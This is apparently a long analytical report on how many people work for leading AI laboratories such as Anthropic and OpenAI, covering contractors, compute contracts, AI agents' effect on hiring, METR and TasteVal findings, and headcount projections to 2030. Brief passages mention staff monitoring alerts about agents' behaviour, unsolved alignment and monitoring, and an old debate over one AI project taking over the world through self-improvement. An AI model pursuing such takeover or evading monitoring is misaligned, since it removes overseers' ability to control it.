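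The estimate for data workers starts from spending. Each major laboratory spends roughly $1 billion a year on human-made data, according to a 2025 TIME article cited in Lu's *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (2025). That may be high for 2025, because Oxford Economics (2025), in a study that Scale AI paid for, estimated the whole American data-labelling market at $2.7 billion to $5 billion in 2024. But the industry has since grown quickly, and Mercor's revenue alone was running at $2 billion a year in June 2026. The table therefore uses a range of $1 billion to $2 billion a year for Anthropic.

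If two-thirds of that goes to workers, as at Mercor, and they earn an average of $50 to $100 an hour, it pays for about 3,000 to 13,000 full-time workers. Pay varies widely. Recruiters were offering lawyers $400 an hour in October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), while TIME reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers labelling harmful text for OpenAI took home less than $2 an hour. If much of Anthropic's budget goes to workers in poorer countries, the number of people could be far higher. If everyone worked part-time, at about 12 hours a week, the same work would occupy roughly 10,000 to 43,000 people.

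The estimate for suppliers divides Anthropic's $40 billion of yearly compute spending by the supplier's revenue per employee. The two ends of the range come from Nvidia, which earns about $7.2 million per employee, and Alphabet, which earns about $2.4 million. This assumes that serving Anthropic takes as many people per dollar of revenue as the supplier's other business. It probably takes fewer, because serving one very large customer is simpler than serving millions of small ones.

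The data-centre estimate is even weaker. Its lower end counts only the jobs Anthropic expected from the Texas and New York project. The upper end multiplies that number by nine, because Anthropic expects to incur about nine times $50 billion in computing and other commitments by the end of 2030. Many of those sites do not exist yet, and their builders will not all work at the same time. Some operators work for cloud companies and may also appear in the suppliers' row.

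The lower figure for consultants assumes a few hundred full-time specialists at the joint venture and other partners. The upper figure assumes that, of the 30,000 people Accenture planned to train, a third work mainly on Claude, which is probably too many.

Many of these people also serve Anthropic's rivals. Mercor's customers include OpenAI and Google DeepMind, Nvidia sells chips to almost every laboratory, and a consultant may install Claude for one client and ChatGPT for the next. The estimates for data workers and suppliers therefore count only the share of labour that Anthropic pays for. Counting whole workforces would include the same people in the total for each laboratory they serve.

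### Flexible labour and fixed computing bills

Using outside data workers lets a laboratory grow and shrink quickly. In November 2025, Mercor ended a large project for Meta and dropped thousands of contractors, Business Insider reported. Mercor soon offered them similar work on another project at lower pay. Workers told The Verge and New York Magazine that deadlines often became shorter and pay fell as projects went on. The laboratory avoids the cost of idle staff partly because these workers go unpaid between projects.

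Data suppliers depend heavily on the laboratories. Mercor, for example, earned about 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from companies that build general-purpose models. A laboratory can also stop using a supplier fairly easily. Meta paused its work with Mercor after a security incident in March 2026 and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子. But an incident at a shared supplier can affect several laboratories at once.

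Anthropic's computing contracts are much less flexible. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It owes this $276.2 billion even if it does not use the capacity, though it pays only as the suppliers deliver it. If Anthropic uses less than it promised, it must pay Google the difference, and similar terms apply to Amazon. It can cancel the Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and does not correct it, according to *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

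Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments, most of them for compute, had reached $900.9 billion by 10 November. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), Dario Amodei said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, a level it expects to exceed about nine times out of ten. This precaution depends on the accuracy of the forecasts, and revenue from a product this new is hard to predict.

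Fixed costs help a company while its sales are rising but become a heavy burden if sales fall. Zinner (2026) reports in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* that compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of it a year later. If revenue in the first half of 2026 had been half as large and compute costs had stayed the same, they would have taken 110% of revenue. Anthropic would still owe most of this money if it dismissed its entire staff. Many of its customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

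Anthropic also relies increasingly on Amazon, Google and Microsoft to resell Claude. The share of its revenue that comes through their marketplaces rose from 11% in 2023 to 48% in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic could therefore lose both computing capacity and customers in a dispute with one of the three. All three have also invested in Anthropic and develop competing AI products. Anthropic warned investors that these suppliers could put their own computing needs first and learn about its business from what it buys.

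Anthropic has some protection because its software can divide work among several kinds of chips and several cloud companies. Leasing more sites directly will make it less dependent on the three clouds but more dependent on Broadcom. Broadcom may lend it up to $42 billion for chip rent, at 9% interest that Anthropic can add to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

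## Whether AI agents replace hiring

A laboratory can give work to AI agents as well as to employees and suppliers. Agents are models that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, using tools such as a code editor. If agents do work that employees would otherwise have done, headcount should stop growing or fall. But if they make each employee more productive, more projects become worth doing, and the laboratory may hire more people to run them.

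Whether AI agents replace hiring depends on how much more work is worth doing once they are available. Suppose 100 employees finish 1,000 projects a year, and agents then double what each employee can finish. The laboratory needs only 50 people if there are still 1,000 projects worth doing, but 150 if the lower cost per project raises that number to 3,000.

OpenAI's finance chief expects more work to become worth doing. An essay on OpenAI's website argues that better models let a business fix processes that once took too much specialist time, or enter markets it could not serve profitably. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells such models, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly reports that working with Claude has given employees far more ideas than the company can pursue. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to reduce a type of software error. The engineer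 in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Without Claude the work would probably not have been done, so agents that do this kind of work do not replace anyone.

### Headcount since agents arrived

Anthropic provides the clearest test, because Claude took over most of the company's programming in little more than a year. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic added to its main codebase before the preview of Claude Code in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026. The company's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code.

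Anthropic's staff kept growing about 2.7-fold a year, and its technical staff grew at a similar rate, even though agents are best at programming. The company's study of its own workforce found less hiring for junior technical jobs, so agents seem to have changed whom Anthropic hired more than how many people it hired.

Agents may still have reduced hiring. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, and without agents the company might have needed far more people to support that growth. OpenAI's headcount may also have stopped rising at about 4,500, although the July count could be out of date. But the record does rule out the claim that heavy use of agents has already stopped a successful laboratory from growing its staff.

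### How much work the code represents

The share of code that Claude writes is a poor measure of how much labour it saves. Anthropic's typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

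Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* was more sceptical, describing a fourfold gain as very unlikely if that means AI is as useful as making technical employees four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking.

Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated what eight times as much code would mean for research. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time programming and that AI did not help with the other half. A standard economic model then gives the increase in each researcher's output:

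8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The exponent is the share of time spent programming. Research also depends on compute, so Kwa then applied an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour an exponent of 0.55:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

In Kwa's personal view, which some colleagues at METR disputed, eight times as much code would make research progress about 1.8 times as fast. The actual speedup could be smaller if Claude writes longer programs than people do for the same purpose, or larger if it also helps with other work.

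Faster programming also creates delays elsewhere. Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck, even though an automated reviewer now checks each change. Reviewing code requires experience, which may help explain why the company still wanted senior engineers while hiring fewer junior ones.

### OpenAI's agent-workdays

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Many agents can run at once, and the total includes agents that other agents start. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked.

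The figure measures how long agents work rather than what they produce. Three hours spent on a mistake count the same as three hours spent on a discovery, and a faster model that did the same work in half the time would halve the figure. It also leaves out some agent use and the time people spend giving instructions and checking results. Agents still needed a good deal of help. Over six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

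The ratio's count of humans is also broad, because OpenAI classes everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of agents, valued at list prices, was doubling roughly every month. The heaviest tenth of researchers each used more than $7,000 of computing a day on agents, over ten times the median. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $1.75 million, which exceeds the average annual cost of an Anthropic employee. OpenAI probably pays less than list prices to run its own models, but agents still cost it money.

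Agents replaced some human help at OpenAI. Several teams had held regular sessions where researchers could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. That team still needed its members, who used the time to improve other systems.

High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote, and people still set OpenAI's research priorities. Other laboratories seem to work similarly. According to *rTaste* (2026), METR assessed four leading laboratories and saw no sign that any of them left research priorities or budgets to agents.

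### METR's results from November 2026

METR's tests show a similar gap between doing research tasks and deciding what to do. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. According to Anthropic, this horizon has been doubling roughly every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly on those with checkable answers.

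Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff did not consider any of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured how much a better model helps the person using it. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and had eight hours of working time to make the same model-training program run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The experiment was a small pilot on one narrow task, and it compared two models rather than working with and without AI.

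METR also studied whether AI was speeding up Anthropic as a whole. It spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reported METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI help accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that these figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone, close to Kwa's July estimate of 1.8.

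The doubling is uncertain. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) states that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion about them.

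If METR is right, AI greatly sped up Anthropic's research during a period when the company more than doubled its staff. This fits the prediction that hiring can grow as agents become more productive.

### Can agents choose good experiments?

Researchers often call the ability to pick good problems and experiments "research taste". If agents lack it, a laboratory needs people to direct them. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste, designing experiments and drawing conclusions from the results.

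The researchers created eight tasks, including choosing training data and fine-tuning models. In each attempt, the model under test described an experiment in words, and a separate agent wrote the code, ran it and reported back. The same agent did this in every attempt, so differences in programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each attempt had 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total.

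Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, with at least two for each task. The experts had the same coding agent and the same limits, and could not use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt on each task became the standard for comparison:

compute multiplier = chip-hours the expert needed ÷ chip-hours the model needed to reach the same score

If an expert needs 20 hours and a model needs ten, the multiplier is 2.

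| TasteVal result | |
|---|---|
| Best model's multiplier (Claude Opus 5.5) | 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) |
| Average cost of an attempt | $282 for Opus 5.5, $9,123 for an expert |
| Time for the multiplier to double | 14 months before December 2025, 3 months since |
| Time for the quality of final results to double | 14.6 months, with no clear acceleration |

The last two rows show that models became much quicker at reaching a good result, but their final results improved far more slowly. The confidence interval is wide mainly because the tasks differ so much.

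The tasks were also easier to judge than most real research, because models received a reliable score after each experiment. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure of the size of the drop. Unlike the strongest experts, Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to luck.

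None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a component that was new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the test cannot show that people are better at inventing methods. The results suggest that a laboratory may soon need fewer people to plan experiments. But because the test gave everyone the problem to solve, the results do not show that agents can decide which problems to use the chips on.

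### What happens when labour grows faster than compute

Agents can multiply a laboratory's labour quickly, but experiments also need chips. Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used this common form:

Y = [a × C^r + (1 − a) × L^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Y is research output, C is compute for experiments, and L is human and AI labour. The number a sets the weight of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labour can replace compute. When σ is high, researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully, but when it is low, they cannot make progress without running more experiments.

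Suppose compute, labour and output all start at 1, and a is 0.5. Labour then rises tenfold while compute stays the same. With σ = 0.5, r is −1:

Y = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 10) = 1.8

With σ = 2, r is 0.5:

Y = (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² = 4.3

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with 10 times the labour and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (low) | 1.8 | 2.0 | 10 |
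| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 (high) | 4.3 | 30 | 10 |

At the low elasticity, output can at most double without extra compute, however many agents the laboratory runs, but at the high elasticity more labour keeps raising output.

In the same model, if labour rises tenfold while compute stays fixed, an extra researcher adds 97% less than before at the low elasticity and about a third less at the high one. A laboratory short of chips would therefore have good reason to stop hiring researchers. If compute also rises tenfold, an extra researcher adds as much as at the start. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year, which may be one reason it keeps hiring.

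Choosing better experiments works like adding compute. If agents used chips 2.3 times as efficiently as before, output at the low elasticity would rise to 3.7 instead of 1.8. But agents also run on chips, so a laboratory with a fixed supply has to divide it among agents, experiments and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute for each of these uses as a separate possible bottleneck.

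These calculations assume that an agent can do everything a researcher does. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines the case where some research tasks still need people. It finds an upper limit on research capacity, even with unlimited AI labour:

limit = H ÷ (1 − s)^(1 ÷ (1 − e))

H is human labour, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and e is how easily one research task can replace another, which must be below 1. If e is 0.5, the limit is 100 times what the people could do alone when AI can do 90% of tasks, and four times when it can do half. In both cases, doubling the number of people doubles the limit, so a laboratory with plenty of agents would still gain from hiring people who can do the remaining tasks.

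### Estimates from laboratory data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how much the laboratories shifted from labour to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift suggests that one can easily replace the other.

Two measures of compute led to opposite results. With compute measured as the total amount of calculation, the elasticity was 2.58, so labour could easily replace compute. With compute measured as the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

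The answers differ depending on whether compute is measured in calculations or in large experiments, because calculations became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation halves but the largest models need eight times as many calculations, an experiment at that size costs four times as much. The laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like switching to a cheaper input if the unit is a calculation, but like paying more for something they could not do without if the unit is a large experiment.

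Which measure is better depends on whether small experiments predict results in large models. If they do, researchers can test ideas on fewer chips, but they need large experiments if methods that work on small models often fail on large ones.

Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and their headcounts were PitchBook estimates that did not separate researchers from other staff. They also lacked data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant and pushes the second estimate towards zero. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. All the data predate the heavy use of agents.

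OpenAI's safety restrictions in August 2026 provide a small piece of newer evidence that compute was limiting at least some of the company's research. In one week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on its Astra models fell by 59%, but work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. OpenAI's researchers evidently had other experiments waiting for chips.

### Sales, security and legal work

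By April 2026, every department at OpenAI, including legal, finance and recruiting, was generating most of its AI text with the company's Codex agent, according to NeuronFeed. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic were still recruiting heavily for sales that spring.

Some of this work needs people for reasons other than skill. A bank that signs a large contract may want a person who can make promises and answer for a failure. A listed company's managers are responsible for its financial controls, even if an agent checks them. A lawyer can use an agent to draft a contract, but the company still needs someone with the authority to accept the terms.

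Laboratories may need more people for security work as agents do more. OpenAI's staff, for example, now have to respond quickly to alerts about agents' behaviour. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Laboratories will need people to do some of the checking until they can trust agents to check other agents.

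These needs limit how far a laboratory can shrink, but they do not determine its size. A lawyer with good agents may handle several times as many contracts. Customers could also become more willing to deal with agents. For now, sales staff seem harder to replace than programmers, because customers have a say in whether they deal with a person.

### Could a few hundred people run a leading laboratory?

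The best argument for a small laboratory starts with the work agents already do well. They write most of Anthropic's code, and in TasteVal the best model planned experiments more efficiently than experts at about a thirtieth of the cost. Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% with roughly $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

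A laboratory of a few hundred people could avoid much of the coordination that slows a company of thousands. DeepSeek and Moonshot have already built strong models at that size. Such a laboratory could rent its data centres and sell through cloud companies, as Anthropic does for nearly half its revenue. Anthropic expects that a 100-person company will increasingly be able to do the work of one with 1,000. Lifland and colleagues forecast that, without a deliberate slowdown, AIs doing research without humans will probably become more useful than the best human team without AI sometime in 2027.

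The strongest argument against agents replacing hiring is that larger rivals can use agents too. If all 5,300 Anthropic employees used agents at the rate of OpenAI's researchers, 3.1 agent-workdays per person per day, people and agents together would provide about 21,700 workdays of labour a day. A laboratory of 300 would need about 71 agent-workdays per person to match that. In June 2026, even the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI were running a little over 60 agent-hours a day, or about 7.5 agent-workdays. Agent use is growing fast enough that 71 may become possible, but a person directing that many agents would have little time to check any of their work. More agents may also not bring better ideas. *rTaste* found that a team of agents did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent using the same model.

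Staying small would also save little compared with what a lab spends on compute. Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on staff in the third quarter of 2026 and nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure. At the same average cost per employee, cutting its staff from 5,300 to 300 would save about $1.6 billion a quarter, enough to buy roughly 16% more compute. Much of the saving would be in shares rather than cash, so the actual increase in compute would be smaller. An employee who helps the company use its chips better or win another large customer can easily be worth the cost.

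For now, a small laboratory is probably at a disadvantage, because agents still need people to choose problems and check results, and a company with thousands of employees has more people who can do both. A research group of a few hundred inside a much larger company seems more plausible, with most other staff working on sales, products and security. If agents learn to choose problems as well as the best researchers, extra research staff will add little, and a small laboratory with as many chips as its larger rivals could compete. Very few people in such a laboratory would control a great deal of AI labour.

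## How large a leading laboratory could become

The idea that a small group might direct a great deal of machine labour is older than OpenAI. Before any leading laboratory had employees, writers on AI disagreed about whether the work would need a large organisation.

### Early expectations

In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over whether one small team could pull far ahead of everyone else. They wrote most of the exchange as blog posts in 2008.

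Yudkowsky thought that intelligence depended mainly on a few deep insights about how to design a mind. He expected a well-designed AI to need so little data that "a small pool of programmer-teachers" could start it off, and he expected it to improve its own design later. He also doubted that ten thousand researchers could do in one year what a hundred could do in a hundred years.

Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements spread across an economy. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart planned to use each new tool to build better ones, but he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. Twenty insights that each doubled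 a system's power would make it about a million times more powerful, but Hanson thought one project would need around sixty doublings to take over the world.

In staff and money, the laboratories have followed Hanson's account more closely. OpenAI and Anthropic employ thousands of people and depend on many suppliers, and DeepSeek, using mostly published methods, came within months of them. Yudkowsky was closer to right about data. Laboratories train models on huge collections of electronic text, whereas the staff of Cyc, a project Hanson admired, entered facts by hand. METR estimates that AI has sped up research at Anthropic less than twofold. Both writers were arguing about larger changes, so the debate's central question is still open.

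The philosopher Nick Bostrom returned to the size of a successful project in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), Bostrom thought a project might be quite small if most of the necessary insights were already public and a small team only had to combine them. He also distinguished the group that does the work from the group that controls it.

DeepSeek's team of about 200 people partly fits the first idea, although larger laboratories had already reached the same level. Anthropic illustrates the second, because seven co-founders and a small trust hold most of the formal power over a company of 5,300 people.

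Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in the same discussion that large groups usually overtake small ones, because the rest of the world does more research than any one team. He estimated that a team with a budget of $1 billion would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. Anthropic's operating costs ran at about $34 billion a year in early 2026, so by the same arithmetic it would have to become roughly 300 times as productive. Christiano also expected a small group to sell its technology, because it is worth more when more people use it. OpenAI and Anthropic both sold theirs, which created many of their jobs.

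### Extending the 2025 trends

The September 2025 analysis that put OpenAI at 7,400 employees also projected the staff of three laboratories to 2033. Its author then repeated the calculation for OpenAI and Anthropic using Epoch AI's counts instead of the market-research estimates. The starting figures for that second version, marked "implied" in the table, were calculated backwards from its results.

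| | Staff, September 2025 | Yearly growth | July 2027 | July 2030 | July 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, mostly market research | 7,400 | 2.0-fold | 26,000 | 210,000 | 1.8 million |
| OpenAI, Epoch AI's counts | about 2,800 (implied) | 1.7-fold | 7,400 | 37,000 | 180,000 |
| Anthropic, mostly market research | 2,300 | 2.4-fold | 11,000 | 160,000 | 2.4 million |
| Anthropic, Epoch AI's counts | about 1,800 (implied) | 3.0-fold | 14,000 | 360,000 | 9.4 million |
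| Google DeepMind | 6,700 | 1.4-fold | 11,000 | 30,000 | 80,000 |

The two versions differ so much because growth compounds for nearly five years. OpenAI starts about 2.6 times larger in the first version, and its faster growth multiplies that gap by 2.2, so the 2030 figures differ almost sixfold. Anthropic starts smaller with Epoch AI's counts, but faster growth easily makes up for this. A company that triples every year grows about 200-fold by July 2030, compared with 69-fold for one that grows 2.4-fold a year.

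Small choices about the data can also change the projections. Some market-research counts give only a year, and assigning them to a different date within that year could change a growth rate by as much as 0.4. If Anthropic's rate were 2.8 instead of 2.4, its projected staff in 2030 would be twice as large.

#### The first year

Employee counts from 2026 provide a check on the first year. The first version gives Anthropic about 5,500 employees at the end of September 2026, and the second gives about 5,400. The actual number was about 5,300, as EconoTimes reported from the company's filing. Both versions came close, but this result doesn't show which is better, because a lower start with faster growth leads to nearly the same number after one year. Anthropic's estimated growth over that year was 2.7-fold, halfway between the two versions' rates.

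For OpenAI, the market-research trend gives 14,800 employees in September 2026, while Epoch AI's counts give about 4,800. The Financial Times put the actual number at about 4,500 in March, as Fortune (2026) reported. Even if OpenAI then hired on schedule towards its target of 8,000, it would have had only about 6,900 employees by the end of September. The projection of 210,000 for 2030 therefore started from a number that was probably far too high. No reliable recent count of Google DeepMind's employees is available to compare with the projected 9,400.

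#### Why the trends must slow

The projections, which their author called reckless, would give OpenAI 32 billion employees by 2047, several times the world's population. In the first version, the three laboratories would employ about 4.3 million people in 2033. That is two-thirds as many as the whole American technology industry employs now, and about twice Walmart's 2.1 million. The author expected shortages of particular skills before 2033 but no hard limit on finding employees.

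OpenAI was expecting slower growth at the time. In September 2025, The Information reported financial projections that implied around $40 billion of research spending in 2030, excluding computing. Most of that would apparently go to pay. Recent costs at Anthropic and OpenAI's London office ranged from $1.4 million to $3 million per person, so $40 billion would employ 13,000 to 29,000 people. That excludes sales and other departments, but they would need more than 180,000 people to bring the total to 210,000.

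### Earlier technology companies at the same revenue

Other companies have passed through the revenue levels that OpenAI and Anthropic are reaching. The table uses their annual reports for the year when revenue was near $30 billion and the first year it exceeded $100 billion. The last column applies the elasticity of headcount with respect to revenue between those two years.

| | Near $30 billion | Employees | First year above $100 billion | Employees | Elasticity |
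|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (later Alphabet) | $29.3 billion (2010) | 24,400 | $110.9 billion (2017) | 80,110 | 0.89 |
| Meta (then Facebook) | $27.6 billion (2016) | 17,048 | $117.9 billion (2021) | 71,970 | 0.99 |
| Microsoft | $28.4 billion (2002) | about 50,500 | $110.4 billion (2018) | about 131,000 | 0.70 |
| Amazon | $34.2 billion (2010) | 33,700 | $107.0 billion (2015) | 230,800 | 1.69 |
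| Nvidia | $27.0 billion (year to January 2023) | 26,196 | $130.5 billion (year to January 2025) | about 36,000 | 0.20 |
| Anthropic | about $35 billion (year to September 2026) | about 5,300 | | | 0.41 so far |

Anthropic has between a third and a tenth as many employees as the other companies had at similar revenue. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* (2026) slightly overstates the contrast with Google by giving Google 32,000 employees at $30 billion in revenue. Google had that many employees at the end of 2011, after a year with almost $38 billion in revenue.

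Adjusting for inflation and for differences in accounting narrows the gap further. Microsoft's 2002 revenue would be worth over $50 billion today. Anthropic reports gross revenue, which includes money that resellers keep, and Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) warned that this inflates its figures relative to those of companies that report net revenue. Neither adjustment comes close to explaining a fivefold difference from Google.

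#### Why some needed so many more people

Amazon stored and delivered physical goods, so it needed more warehouse workers as orders grew, and its staff grew faster than its revenue. Nvidia needed few extra people because it designs chips and pays other companies to manufacture them. When demand for AI chips rose, it could sell far more copies of the same designs, at high prices, to a small number of very large customers. Its revenue per employee has kept rising, and Epoch AI put it at $5.1 million, based on a later annual report.

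Staff at Google and Meta grew almost as fast as revenue, which is more surprising because both sell advertisements mostly through automatic auctions that can handle a new advertiser without a new employee. Both companies used their profits to enter other businesses, such as cloud computing and phones at Google and virtual-reality headsets at Meta. Meta also hired many people to deal with harmful posts. Microsoft, whose software costs almost nothing to copy, built large sales and support organisations for business customers and bought companies such as LinkedIn.

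A company whose product needs few people can still come to employ a great many if its owners spend the profits on new products. OpenAI has started to do this with devices, robots and chips. Anthropic has kept to fewer products and looks more like Nvidia for now, because both leave most of the physical work to suppliers.

Past hiring at other companies is another guide. Google had 5,680 employees at the end of 2005, about as many as Anthropic has now, and 19,835 four years later. Facebook grew from 6,337 employees at the end of 2013 to 25,105 at the end of 2017. If Anthropic grew at either company's rate, it would have about 18,500 to 21,000 employees in September 2030. Both companies were among the most successful of their time, but neither came close to growing 2.7-fold a year from that size.

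### Three scenarios for 2030

Each scenario below illustrates what a single assumption would lead to by September 2030. Anthropic starts with 5,300 employees in September 2026 and revenue of $68 billion a year, its third-quarter rate. OpenAI starts with revenue of $40 billion a year and an assumed 6,000 employees, which is between its last reported count and its year-end target.

| Scenario | Assumption | Anthropic, 2030 | OpenAI, 2030 |
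|---|---|---|---|
| The trend continues | Staff grow 2.7-fold a year at Anthropic and 2.1-fold at OpenAI | 280,000 | 117,000 |
| Headcount follows revenue, slower growth | Revenue grows 1.5-fold a year; elasticity is 0.41 at Anthropic and 0.55 at OpenAI | 10,000 | 15,000 |
| Headcount follows revenue, faster growth | Revenue doubles every year; same elasticities | 17,000 | 28,000 |
| Agents halt hiring | Staff follow the trend until September 2027 and then stay level | 14,000 | 13,000 |

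#### The trend continues

This scenario would make Anthropic larger than Alphabet is today. In the scenario's final year, Anthropic would have to add about 177,000 people, or nearly 490 a day. Hiring on that scale is possible, since Amazon added about 500,000 employees in 2020, but most of those jobs were in warehouses and delivery, where training is short. If 56% of Anthropic's employees were still technical, as they are now, it would have nearly 160,000 technical staff.

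The United States has millions of technology workers, so laboratories would not run out of general engineers, but they might run out of experienced AI researchers. Laboratories already pay heavily to compete for this small group. Ingham reported an average cost of £2.3 million for OpenAI's London staff. Training new graduates would increase the supply, but at this growth rate almost two-thirds of the staff would always have less than a year's service, leaving few people to train them.

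Money is an even tighter limit. At $1.4 million each, 280,000 employees would cost about $390 billion a year. If staff costs stayed at 10% of revenue, as in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic would need yearly revenue of $3.9 trillion. That is about 13% of American GDP, which Gil (2026) put at roughly $30 trillion in *Random thoughts while gazing at the misty AI Frontier*. The average cost would fall if most new employees had ordinary jobs, but even at $300,000 each the total would be $84 billion, more than Anthropic's present yearly revenue.

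A safety pause that stopped net hiring for one year would reduce the projected 2030 headcount from 280,000 to 104,000, because it would interrupt compounding growth. A new law could have the same effect if it delayed the model releases that fund hiring.

#### Headcount follows revenue

Revenue growth of 1.5-fold a year is roughly what OpenAI's 2025 projections implied for the years to 2029, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both been growing much faster. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to over $20 billion in 2025 and over $40 billion in August 2026, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI被曝ARR破2000亿，官宣首席营收官再换帅* (2026). Futurum Group reported that Anthropic's rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in late May 2026.

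Growth at that speed cannot last long, because revenue would soon become enormous. Anthropic's revenue would reach about $344 billion in 2030 if it grew 1.5-fold a year. If it doubled every year, it would reach about $1.09 trillion, more than twice Alphabet's current annualized revenue.

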